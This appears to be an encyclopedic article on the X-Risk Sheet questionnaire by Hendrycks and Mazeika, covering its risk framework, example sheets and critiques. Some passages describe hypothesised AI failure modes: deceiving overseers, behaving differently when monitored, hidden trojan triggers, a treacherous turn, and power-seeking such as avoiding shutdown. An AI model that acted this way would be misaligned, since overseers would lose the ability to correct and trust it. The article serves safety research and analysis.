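# X-Risk Sheets: Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for machine-learning researchers

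## The 2022 paper and the ideas behind the form

An X-Risk Sheet is a fifteen-question form on which machine-learning researchers explain how their paper bears on existential risk from artificial intelligence. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, most clearly by causing human extinction. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika introduced the form in Appendix C of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to analyzing such risks. Hendrycks was then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mazeika was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They designed the form for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. The first version of the guide came out on 13 June 2022 and the seventh and last on 20 September.

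The guide addresses both safety specialists and mainstream machine-learning researchers, with whom existential risk had been an awkward subject. *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2022), first circulated in 2021, had set out a research agenda for academics without discussing existential risk in full. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), which appeared shortly before the guide, covered much of the same ground with existential risk in the foreground. In it, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks explained that many of the academics for whom the earlier paper was intended would not have been receptive to the full discussion.

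The guide takes a cautious tone. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe existential risk from AI as a concern about the future that people often think improbable, and they cite single-digit percentage estimates of the risk over the next century. They argue that it deserves attention for the same reason that other rare disasters deserve preparation, and they give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A researcher can fill in the form without believing that catastrophe is likely.

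Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned that much safety research aims to reduce existential risk, yet papers rarely explain how they would do so. They found the hazard analysis in the literature "inchoate". A paper on spotting unusual inputs, for instance, might report better detection scores on photographs without explaining any of the steps between those scores and an averted catastrophe. The form is a place to write those steps down. Its vocabulary comes mostly from safety engineering, with one idea added for AI.

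### The risk equation

A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika combine them in what they call a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Their example is an industrial plant that might leak chemicals. The owners can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building the plant far from any town, and the vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. Each step lowers the risk even if the other two terms stay the same.

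The equation is a way of sorting safety measures and can be used without numbers. "Hazard" covers both how severe a danger is and how common, and the multiplication sign shows only that the terms interact. An analyst could calculate expected risk by weighting each hazard by its probability and adding up the results, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not try this for AI.

For accidents that people can recover from, Hendrycks and Mazeika add ability to cope to the equation as a divisor, so the better a town can treat casualties and clean up, the smaller the risk. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and they conclude that the risk would be infinite. Taken literally, this would make the equation useless for comparing projects, because every existential risk would be infinite. The conclusion works better as a reason to put prevention ahead of recovery.

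A second measure in the guide, "nines of reliability", does allow comparison. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so a success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Hendrycks and Mazeika assume for simplicity that existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate. Under that assumption, each additional nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely and civilization's expected lifetime ten times longer, so it is worth improving an already fairly safe system well beyond the level of safety an ordinary industry would accept.

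Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the equation to AI by matching its terms to the four research areas that Hendrycks and colleagues had laid out earlier. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring reduces exposure by identifying misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behavior. Alignment research addresses hazards within the model, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. Systemic safety deals with a model's surroundings, including the security of the computers that store it and the quality of political leaders' decisions in a crisis, and can lower all three terms. The match is loosest for monitoring, because a detector reduces exposure only if a person or an automatic safeguard responds to its alarm.

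The guide lists eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" in place of toxic chemicals. A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail. Some of the eight depend on how people use AI. People could turn it into weapons, flood public debate with machine-made persuasion, or hand over so many tasks that they lose the skill to govern themselves. A powerful group could also use AI to entrench its own values permanently. Other hazards arise in the systems themselves. Developers may give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as watch time instead of wellbeing, and the system may pursue it to a harmful extreme. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this proxy misspecification. New abilities or goals may emerge that nobody planned. A system may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or deceive its overseers because deception gets results. As an industry precedent for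 deception, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only during monitoring.

### Direct and diffuse effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that requiring researchers to pick one hazard and show how their work removes it would exclude valuable research. Older methods of hazard analysis start from a failure and trace a chain of events back to a "root cause". This works for a burst pipe but poorly for accidents in large organizations, which often have several causes that feed back on one another, and where a small slip can have large consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika follow safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson, who treat safety as a property of a whole system of people, rules and machines. On this view, it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to look for the one event that set it off.

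The form therefore has separate questions about direct and diffuse effects. Research has a direct effect if it works on a particular hazard, vulnerability or failure mode, and a diffuse effect if it works through contributing factors, such as the quality of monitoring tools, the price of safety features, or the resources of a company's safety team. Another of these factors is safety culture, meaning the attitudes of a system's creators toward safety. The guide quotes the judgment that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

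Research on uncertainty estimates, for example, has a diffuse effect. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time, its operators soon learn to ignore the figure. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to a chemical plant with badly calibrated dials, where workers stop looking at the dials and miss a real warning. Recalibrating the dials makes an accident less likely, even though it doesn't remove any poison from the tanks.

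The same work can have both kinds of effect. Anomaly detection, the guide's running example, automatically flags inputs or behavior unlike anything a system has met before. It can directly reveal a new failure mode or trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters an unfamiliar situation. Better detectors can also spare operators the fatigue of constant alarms and make routine inspection cheaper, which helps with failures that nobody has yet thought of.

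Diffuse effects matter even more because researchers in 2022 could not experiment on the advanced systems that worried them, but could still influence how others would build them. One way is to start early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also point to the Internet, whose early protocols left out security, causing problems that users still face. Another way is to make safety features cheaper, so that a company under commercial pressure has less reason to drop them. Researchers can also have methods ready for a crisis, when, in the economist Milton Friedman's words, what people do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". These strategies explain some of the form's more practical questions, such as whether a result holds on leading-edge models and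 whether a method reduces performance.

Nobody can run a trial to find out which factors prevent an existential catastrophe, so Hendrycks and Mazeika support the systems view with concepts that have proved themselves in dozens of other high-risk fields. These concepts seem most likely to carry over where the weak point is human, as with tired operators or managers who cut corners. It is less certain that they apply to a hazard that, unlike a chemical, might learn to evade its monitors. The long list of factors also makes it easy for an optimistic author to claim a safety benefit, because almost any careful paper has some bearing on standards, documentation or culture. A reader will find it much harder to refute a claim about safety culture than a claim to have reduced a named vulnerability.

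Hendrycks has kept to this approach since. *Complex Systems* (Hendrycks, 2024), a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, stresses that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. The longest warning in the 2022 guide is about one such side effect of safety research itself.

### The safety-capabilities balance

A method that makes an AI system safer may also make it more intelligent, whereas protective clothing does not make chemicals more toxic. Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. An intelligent model avoids more mistakes and can help people decide wisely, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it to bad ends or if its own goals are bad. The authors draw on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, rigorous and quick-witted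 without being honest or kind.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean abilities that are useful across most tasks, such as accuracy, reasoning and planning. A researcher who starts with model A and tries to improve its score on a safety metric might produce model B, which scores higher than A on safety and about the same on general capabilities, or model C, which scores higher than A on both. Someone who saw only the safety scores would count both B and C as progress.

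The extra capability of model C is a capabilities externality, an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. Model B is the clearer gain because only its safety score has changed. Model C's better safety score comes with more intelligence, which could help or harm, so the net effect is hard to judge. Model C may also be no safer than the models the rest of the field would have built anyway in pursuit of better performance.

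Such overlap is common. Pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Work that looks like safety research can also improve capabilities. For example, training a language model on people's preferences tends to make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* gives a similar example in its section *Safety and General Capabilities*, noting that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers.

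A researcher can sometimes divide a goal into parts and work only on those that improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, which can consist of accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the track record warrants) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety would do better to work on calibration or honesty.

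Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance, which means advancing safety relative to general capabilities. They recommend first measuring a method's effect on a safety metric. For an anomaly detector, this could be AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. They then recommend measuring the method's effect on something that tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, or reward in Atari video games.

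The guide uses a plot of image classifiers to show how to read safety and capabilities results together. Ordinary models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so the points form a rising trend. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend and makes it no safer than one would expect at that accuracy. A method that improves detection without a substantial gain in accuracy places the model above the trend. This comparison gives the word "balance" a practical meaning. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities "ratio", but detection scores and classification accuracy have no common unit, so dividing one by the other would give a number with no clear meaning.

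Hendrycks and Mazeika also leave open how strict researchers should be. Their basic request is for a better balance between safety and general capabilities, and a method that greatly improved detection while slightly raising accuracy would meet it. They suggest that researchers who want to be more careful show that their work barely affects general capabilities. The same method might fail that stricter test because it raises accuracy.

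Hendrycks and Mazeika don't think this makes capabilities research bad. They expect humanity to need more capable AI to reach its full potential, and they want safety and capabilities researchers to work together as security engineers do with other software engineers. They advise a division of labor, assuming that researchers can keep the two kinds of progress reasonably separate. They reason that plenty of people already work on making models more capable, and safety researchers can use the results when they arrive.

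## The fifteen questions and the authors' five example sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the form into three parts. Questions 1 to 8 cover a paper's long-term impact on advanced AI, questions 9 to 14 cover the safety-capabilities balance, and question 15 leaves room for other remarks. Researchers write answers to seven questions (1–4, 9, 10 and 15). The other eight have boxes, and a tick is a reason to doubt that the work will reduce existential risk. The form has no score, and no number of ticks at which a paper fails. Hendrycks and Mazeika tell researchers that no single answer is decisive and that they should leave a box empty if the question does not apply. A reader therefore cannot tell whether an empty box means "no" or "not applicable".

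### Long-term impact

Researchers begin with an overview of how their work should reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage them to anticipate objections here or state what would change their minds, in a walkthrough that gives the reason for every question. In question 2, researchers name the hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes that their work directly affects, and in question 3, the contributing factors that it affects diffusely. The walkthrough has long lists to choose from. The direct list runs from weaponized AI to AI systems that collude or make backups of themselves, and the diffuse list includes audits, whistleblowers, job rotation and the study of near-misses. These lists make the questions easier to answer, but a researcher can also copy out terms without explaining them, and several of the example answers do little more than that.

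For question 4, researchers describe a future scenario in which their line of research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. If they cannot think of one, they describe a scenario in which the research would be highly beneficial.

Question 5, the first checkbox, concerns fragile results. Researchers tick it if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so an untested one has little expected value.

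Box 6, on problem difficulty, applies if it is implausible that any practical system could ever markedly outperform humans at the task. The concern is that the first AI with human-level ability would then solve the problem anyway, and earlier work would have mattered little. Hendrycks and Mazeika also worded this question as a choice between a problem at which a system could be markedly superhuman and one that an AI with average human abilities would solve. That version explains the idea better, but a single box cannot record a choice between two options.

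Box 7 covers approaches that depend strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability. It is based on two rules of thumb. The "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton is that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up beating methods built on human expertise. Gilb's law holds that a system is unreliable if it depends on people being reliable.

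Researchers tick box 8, on competitive pressures, if the approach trades off strongly against raw intelligence, other general capabilities or economic utility. A company racing its rivals is likely to drop such an approach, so Hendrycks and Mazeika take a tick as evidence that the approach is not viable without firm regulation.

### The safety-capabilities balance

In question 9, researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the simplest argument is that the work improves safety without appreciably improving general capabilities. Elsewhere in the guide they recommend measuring both effects, but the form has no field for the results, and none of the five example sheets gives a figure in its answer.

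Question 10 is about red teaming, a security term for attacking one's own side's plans to find weaknesses. Researchers name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a devil's advocate question and hope it will add nuance.

A tick in any of the remaining boxes is a sign of capabilities externalities. Researchers tick box 11 if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, and box 12 if it improves, or helps others to research, anything on a list of general goals. Box 13 applies if general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts how well people do at the task. Humans are the existing general intelligences, so a skill that goes with intelligence in people may also go with it in machines. Box 14 applies if safety improves along with, or as a result of, advances in other capabilities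 or in the study of AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers don't need to work this way, because rapid progress in machine learning has already given them many avenues to pursue. Question 15 is for any remaining points, and in the example sheets they use it mostly to justify particular ticks and blanks.

Some of this wording is so broad that a literal reader would tick a box for almost any paper. For example, nearly all safety research advances "the study of AI". Question 12 lists nineteen items, followed by "or similar capabilities". The items include classification and data compression as well as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, so a tick may refer to a routine task or to one of the field's gravest concerns.

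The list has also dated more than any other part of the form. It includes helpfulness, executing clear instructions and models accessing the Internet. In 2022 there was a reason to count helpfulness as a capability, since training on users' preferences tends to make language models smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred that researchers model more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge. All three entries are now ordinary features of AI products. It is unclear whether box 12 applies to a researcher who stops a web-browsing assistant from leaking private data, because that work improves a product that depends on all three. Box 6 has dated too, because superhuman performance now seems implausible at fewer tasks.

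The template that Hendrycks and Mazeika supply for researchers to paste into their papers also has a practical flaw. Seven of its eight boxes, all but the one for fragility, are already ticked, so anyone who forgets to clear them will report warnings that do not apply.

### Boxes that pull against each other

Inventors should tick box 8 as a warning if their method makes models much weaker, since companies will avoid it. Companies will want a method that makes models stronger, but its inventors may have to tick several of boxes 11 to 14, which are warnings about work that advances capabilities. Work that leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged is the most likely to avoid both kinds of warning.

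This preference is an inference from the boxes, since Hendrycks and Mazeika do not describe the form this way. It matches their stricter advice to cautious researchers, but a method could meet their basic request for a better balance and still get ticks in boxes 11 to 14. The form is also stricter about gains than about losses, since a researcher might tick box 12 for a slight improvement in efficiency, but box 8 applies only to a strong trade-off.

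### The adversarial-training sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five papers that had appeared before the guide, so none of the sheets could influence the research it describes. Two of the papers are their own and three are by other researchers. In the sheets for two of those three, they write "we" as if they were the paper's authors.

Their first example is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of a photograph, that causes a model to give a wrong output. Adversarial training searches within a fixed distance of each training input for the change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered inputs. The version in this paper became a common baseline for later research.

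Hendrycks and Mazeika make the connection to existential risk by analogy, comparing an advanced AI system that pursues a flawed proxy for what people want to an attacker with full knowledge of a network's internals. Such a system would find and exploit every weakness in the proxy, so methods that help networks withstand attack might also make proxies harder to game. They acknowledge that adversarial training needs a measure of distance between inputs, and that the measures in the paper may be irrelevant to proxies. But they argue that the method could carry over if someone found a suitable measure, and that advanced systems may need robust vision anyway.

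For direct effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika list reduced vulnerability, misspecified proxies, proxy gaming, and AI "aggressively executing wrong routines". For diffuse effects, they list defense in depth, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that withstand attack, and a safety culture that benefits from a metric to improve. In the catastrophe described in question 4, an AI with significant power over human lives finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what people want.

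They tick box 6, presumably because such small changes rarely fool people, so a system with human-level vision would already have solved the problem. They also tick box 8, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, takes more computation and is harder to implement. They note that most image classifiers in practical use therefore don't use it, though less demanding versions might change that.

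In question 9, the same drawbacks count in the paper's favor. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a method that makes models more secure but lowers ordinary accuracy directly improves the safety-capabilities balance. This follows from their definition, but it also means that a method can improve the balance partly by making models worse, so box 8 is a useful counterweight. Their answer also fits poorly with the one to question 3, which lists the cost of safety features among the factors through which the paper reduces risk. A method that considerably raises training costs makes safety more expensive, at least until someone finds a cheaper version.

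In their example sheet on red teaming, Hendrycks and Mazeika report that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models' overall performance. They still leave boxes 11 and 12 empty because, they say, this was a one-off gain and not part of the paper. Yet in question 1 they credit the paper with a safety benefit that also depends on other people's work, because someone would still have to find a distance measure for proxies. A researcher who counts indirect benefits but not indirect harms will nearly always conclude that a paper improves the balance between safety and capabilities.

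### The other four sheets

The remaining sheets cover four papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote two of them with colleagues, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019). The other two are *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. The table shows every tick in the five sheets.

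| Paper | Subject | Boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resistance to small, harmful changes in inputs | 6 (problem difficulty), 8 (competitive pressures) |
| Jiminy Cricket | Moral behavior in text games | 6 (problem difficulty) |
| Outlier Exposure | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 13 (general aptitude) |
| Neural Cleanse | Detection and removal of hidden triggers | 7 (human unreliability) |
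| Turner and colleagues | Theorems about power-seeking | 8 (competitive pressures) |

That makes 6 ticks in 40 boxes, and only 1 in the 20 boxes about the safety-capabilities balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose these papers as examples of research that reduces existential risk, so the tally does not show how an ordinary safety paper would do. They give no example of a paper that does badly, so newcomers to the form cannot see what a worrying sheet looks like.

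Hendrycks and Mazeika are most candid about capabilities in the Jiminy Cricket sheet. The paper introduces 25 text adventure games with actions labeled for morality, so researchers can measure whether an agent behaves well as it plays. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 could generate text more efficiently. Under red teaming, the sheet's answer acknowledges that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Efficiency and generation are both on the list in question 12, so a literal reader would tick the box. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave it empty because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools offered similar gains. This is sensible, but it relies on a threshold that is not in the question.

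Hendrycks and Mazeika are equally flexible about box 7. They leave it empty for the Jiminy Cricket games, even though people labeled all the moral scenarios, because the finished methods do not rely on human reliability while they run. They tick it for Neural Cleanse, which needs only a small set of clean examples, without explaining why. Another researcher could reasonably have reversed both answers.

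Neural Cleanse is a method for finding trojans, hidden functions that make a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the network, and engineers can then train the bad behavior away even if the reconstruction does not look like the original. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat trojans as a small-scale version of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. They concede that the hidden functions of advanced AI may be very different from today's trojans. In their red-teaming answer, they say that reliable trojan removal might make armed forces trust AI more and so be more willing to weaponize it. They judge that better protection against hijacked systems outweighs this danger. They justify leaving the fragility box empty by citing tests on five datasets and many kinds of attack, but they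 do not address whether the models were state-of-the-art.

The only tick in boxes 11 to 14 is in box 13, for Outlier Exposure. That paper found that training anomaly detectors on a varied set of real outliers greatly improves them, even on kinds of anomaly absent from the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika comment beside the tick that people vary in how well they spot anomalies, and that human-level detection is not enough for some purposes, such as finding intruders in large computer networks. Under red teaming, they suggest that totalitarian governments could use anomaly detection to entrench themselves. They also mention that the research might advance capabilities through active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from, but they leave box 12 empty because little had crossed over between the two fields.

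### The sheet for the power-seeking theorems

The least convincing answers are in the sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from it, across a range of possible goals:

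POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best policy starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, γ is the weight on later rewards relative to earlier ones, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. Turner and colleagues proved that if an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

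Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the fragility box empty for this result and give no reason. There is a strong case for ticking it, given the wording of the question. The theorems cover finite environments and optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to the policies that real systems learn for future work. They illustrated the theory with a small diagram of connected states, not a leading-edge model. In a sequel, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) pointed out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal.

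There are arguments for leaving the box empty. The theorems require few assumptions about the agent's rewards. The question exists because untested solutions have little value, but this paper describes a danger. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the case in the sequel, where they found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker that are not optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect their choices.

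More recent criticism questions how well the theorems apply to real systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but Thorstad argues that counting the options in each state would then reveal little about what the agent will do. Thorstad also objects that "most" refers to rearrangements of the agent's rewards among the states, while an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. If these objections are right, predictions from the theorems depend heavily on how the modeler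 represents the environment.

On the sheet for Turner and colleagues' paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the red-teaming question "N/A" and state in question 9 that the paper has no capabilities externalities. The other four sheets all give the red-teaming question a substantive answer, and this one could have too. Turner and colleagues list several contributions to the general theory of Markov decision processes that they consider of independent interest. These processes are a standard model of sequential decision making, which is on question 12's list. A formal measure of power could also help a developer build agents that seek power. Both effects may be tiny, but the red-teaming question is meant to bring out such possibilities.

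The tick in box 8 is also odd, because it reflects a drawback of future methods for limiting power-seeking, while the theorems themselves have no drawback for developers. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that a system with little desire for power may be less useful, just as an employee without ambition may be less desirable for certain jobs. The answer to question 9, by contrast, is about the paper alone. The form does not make clear whether researchers should assess a paper or the whole line of research it belongs to, and the choice can change the answer.

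For diffuse effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture and "community consensus on the importance of power-seeking". Turner's power-seeking paper did help persuade people. One safety researcher told Turner that they often recommended it to colleagues at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper was a better reference for them than earlier, informal writing. But in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) reported misdirecting thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of a belief, since abandoned, that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximize reward. In the same essay, Turner wryly claims expertise in "irrelevant counting arguments" on the basis of two papers. Turner is still proud of the original paper and considers it well written within its scope.

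Turner's change of mind shows a gap in question 3, which lets researchers list a growing consensus as a benefit without considering whether the argument behind it is sound. A consensus that rests on a weak argument could draw effort away from more serious dangers. The form's closest safeguard against this is the fragility box, which is empty in this sheet.

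## Use in papers and workshops, and the charge of box-ticking

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with eight colleagues, has an X-Risk Sheet in its appendix. It was published in June 2022, the month the guide first appeared. The paper tested how well language models could predict events such as the reopening of the border between the United States and Canada. The team collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles, which they sorted by date so that a model predicting a past event could read only articles published before it. On true/false questions, their best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

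In the sheet for this dataset, Zou and colleagues suggest that automated forecasts could lower existential risk by helping legislators, regulators and company managers make better decisions. Better decisions would make conflict less likely, and with it a rush to turn AI into weapons. In answer to question 4, on what is at stake, they imagine political leaders avoiding "precarious moments that could spark a large-scale conflict".

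They are franker about capabilities. They tick box 12 because forecasting research helps with general prediction and planning. Under red teaming, they quote the computer scientist Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence". They call the link between forecasting and general capabilities "currently unclear" and hope that researchers can engineer better forecasting systems without improving the underlying models. If that proves too difficult, they would advise safety researchers to stop working on the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika had this kind of answer in mind when they invited researchers to say what would change their minds.

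But Zou and colleagues do not say how large a side effect would be too large, or who should measure it. Their condition for stopping is of little use unless someone is responsible for checking it. Their own results gave some cause for concern, since performance improved with model size. Later in 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter advertised a follow-on forecasting competition to the dataset, with $625,000 in prizes, without mentioning capabilities externalities.

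Readers can check some of the answers against the paper. Zou and colleagues leave box 7, on human unreliability, empty because a forecasting system needs only the outcomes of past events, not people's forecasts of them. They trained one kind of model on outcomes alone and another partly on the crowd's daily forecasts. Averaged over model sizes, the outcome-only models scored 37.2 on a combined measure and the others scored 37.8. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model also processed the news differently, but it supports leaving the box empty.

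The most useful answer is the long one to question 15, where Zou and colleagues list reasons to doubt that forecasting reduces extreme risks. Tournaments improve the odds given for events that people already ask about, but noticing overlooked dangers would help more. Nobody knows how to run a tournament that can judge forecasts of very small probabilities. A leader who hears that a disaster has a 3% chance may assume it won't happen, and one who hears that the forecast is uncertain may put off acting until the risk is harder to reduce. These are serious objections to the case made in question 1, and someone who looked only at the boxes would miss them.

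### The dispute over safetywashing

The day after the forecasting paper came out, one of the form's authors mentioned the paper's sheet in an online forum discussion about "safetywashing". Another member had just proposed the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for making a project look more helpful to AI safety than it is. The form's author presented the sheet as a remedy, because researchers would have to explain their thinking and gather evidence that they were not simply advancing capabilities.

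X-Risk Sheets reminded one reader of the safety questionnaires that psychology undergraduates fill in before running a study. As this reader remembered it, most students did what they had always planned to do and adjusted their answers to fit just before the deadline, while a few very conscientious ones used the forms to show how diligently they could tick boxes.

The critic then quoted the forecasting sheet's overview, which mentions political leaders and global turbulence, and argued that it was so abstract that almost any AI paper could claim to help with existential risk, whether or not it did. The critic had worked full-time for about two years on a platform where skilled forecasters tackled questions about AI, but left after coming to believe that this work did not matter much for alignment. If such forms became common, the critic expected more safetywashing, because researchers with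 nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped.

Thomas Woodside replied under the name ThomasW, noting that Hendrycks was Woodside's employer but had not reviewed the comment. Woodside agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they were much more likely to exploit "social influence, blog posts, and vagueness". Without the sheet, the forecasting team would have published the same paper and told funders it was relevant to safety, leaving the critic no written claim to dispute. A researcher can adjust a spoken pitch to each listener, but not a published answer. Woodside also saw a trend of presenting capabilities papers as safety papers, and argued that the form makes researchers who do this either admit it or "construct a contorted and falsifiable argument otherwise".

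The exchange is some evidence for Woodside's view. Within days of publication, a knowledgeable reader had quoted a specific answer and explained in public why work of that kind had seemed unimportant. Few appendices get that much attention. But "falsifiable" is too strong a word for that answer. Zou and colleagues had written that forecasting "could help resolve matters of fact that influence policies", which no observation would refute. Their answer to question 9, which includes a condition for stopping, is closer to a testable claim, but the critic did not discuss it.

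Woodside shared some of the worry about routine use and would not have wanted the form at every conference, preferring to require it only of papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding. That would spare researchers who have nothing to say on the subject, but it would also give the form to the people with most reason to exaggerate, since their funding might depend on their answers. The arrangement would work only if funders examined the evidence for each answer and challenged mistakes. Woodside hoped they would, and conceded that no form could help if they only looked at the boxes.

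Another participant, a trainee in AI policy, complained that colleagues too often justified their work by its second-order benefits, such as better norms or a growing field. Woodside answered that such effects are often very large, and gave the example of a billionaire who had founded a cryptocurrency exchange and was now funding AI safety research. This was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Researchers who fill in the form answer a question about diffuse effects, but they don't have to say how dependable those effects are or whether they could reverse.

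### Seven later sheets

At least seven papers published after the guide's first version include a completed sheet. This count comes from searching the full text of preprints for the form's wording and checking the appendices of likely candidates, so it may miss sheets with reworded questions. Five of the seven, including the one on forecasting, are by Hendrycks, Mazeika and their collaborators. There is little sign that the form caught on with other researchers. Their two papers appeared in November 2022 and January 2023, within about seven months of the guide, and the three most recent papers, from October 2023 to March 2024, are all by Hendrycks, Mazeika and their collaborators.

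The critic's main prediction, about what would happen if the form became routine, remains untested because everyone who filled in these sheets seems to have done so voluntarily. The sheets can still show how carefully willing researchers answer.

One of the outside papers, *The Expertise Problem* (2022), is about training AI systems with feedback from people with specialized knowledge. It builds on reward modeling, in which a system learns from people's judgments what they want. Its red-teaming answer is among the frankest in any sheet. The researchers write that reward modeling had already brought remarkable improvements in text generation, and that further progress could hasten existential risk and might also allow people with less expertise to train advanced systems for antisocial purposes.

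The same researchers answered checkbox questions in words. For question 11, they wrote that their work "does not directly advance capabilities on any applied tasks". For question 12, they described the general research that it would make easier, and for question 13 they wrote "No". Written answers remove the ambiguity of an empty box and let researchers admit a slight effect without deciding whether it deserves a tick.

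*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), the other outside paper, offers a way of thinking about alignment across society, from individuals to nations. It has no trained model or safety score, so the answers on its sheet are broad. On how the work improves safety more than capabilities, the researchers say their framework encourages people to consider safety in its social context before improving capabilities. They think it could speed up general capabilities only as any comprehensive model of society might. The answer is probably true, but one could write much the same about most books on technology policy. This sheet fits the critic's description better than the forecasting one does.

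Researchers in Hendrycks and Mazeika's own circle do not tick the boxes consistently. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) introduces two datasets for predicting how people respond emotionally to videos, with labels from 400 paid annotators. The team ticks box 7 because the labels have to come from people, whose reports of their own feelings are unreliable. That is a sensible reading of the question, but the team could have left the box empty by the reasoning Hendrycks and Mazeika applied to the Jiminy Cricket games, which also relied on human labels.

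Under red teaming, the video team says that predicting emotions may be hard enough to lead to general improvements in video understanding, but in question 15 it calls such advances "highly unlikely". These statements can both be true, but the team doesn't measure how likely the side effect is. It suggests that researchers could improve emotion prediction separately, for instance by collecting more emotional responses. A reader could test whether a better emotion predictor is also better at ordinary video tasks, and the form would be more informative if it asked for that result.

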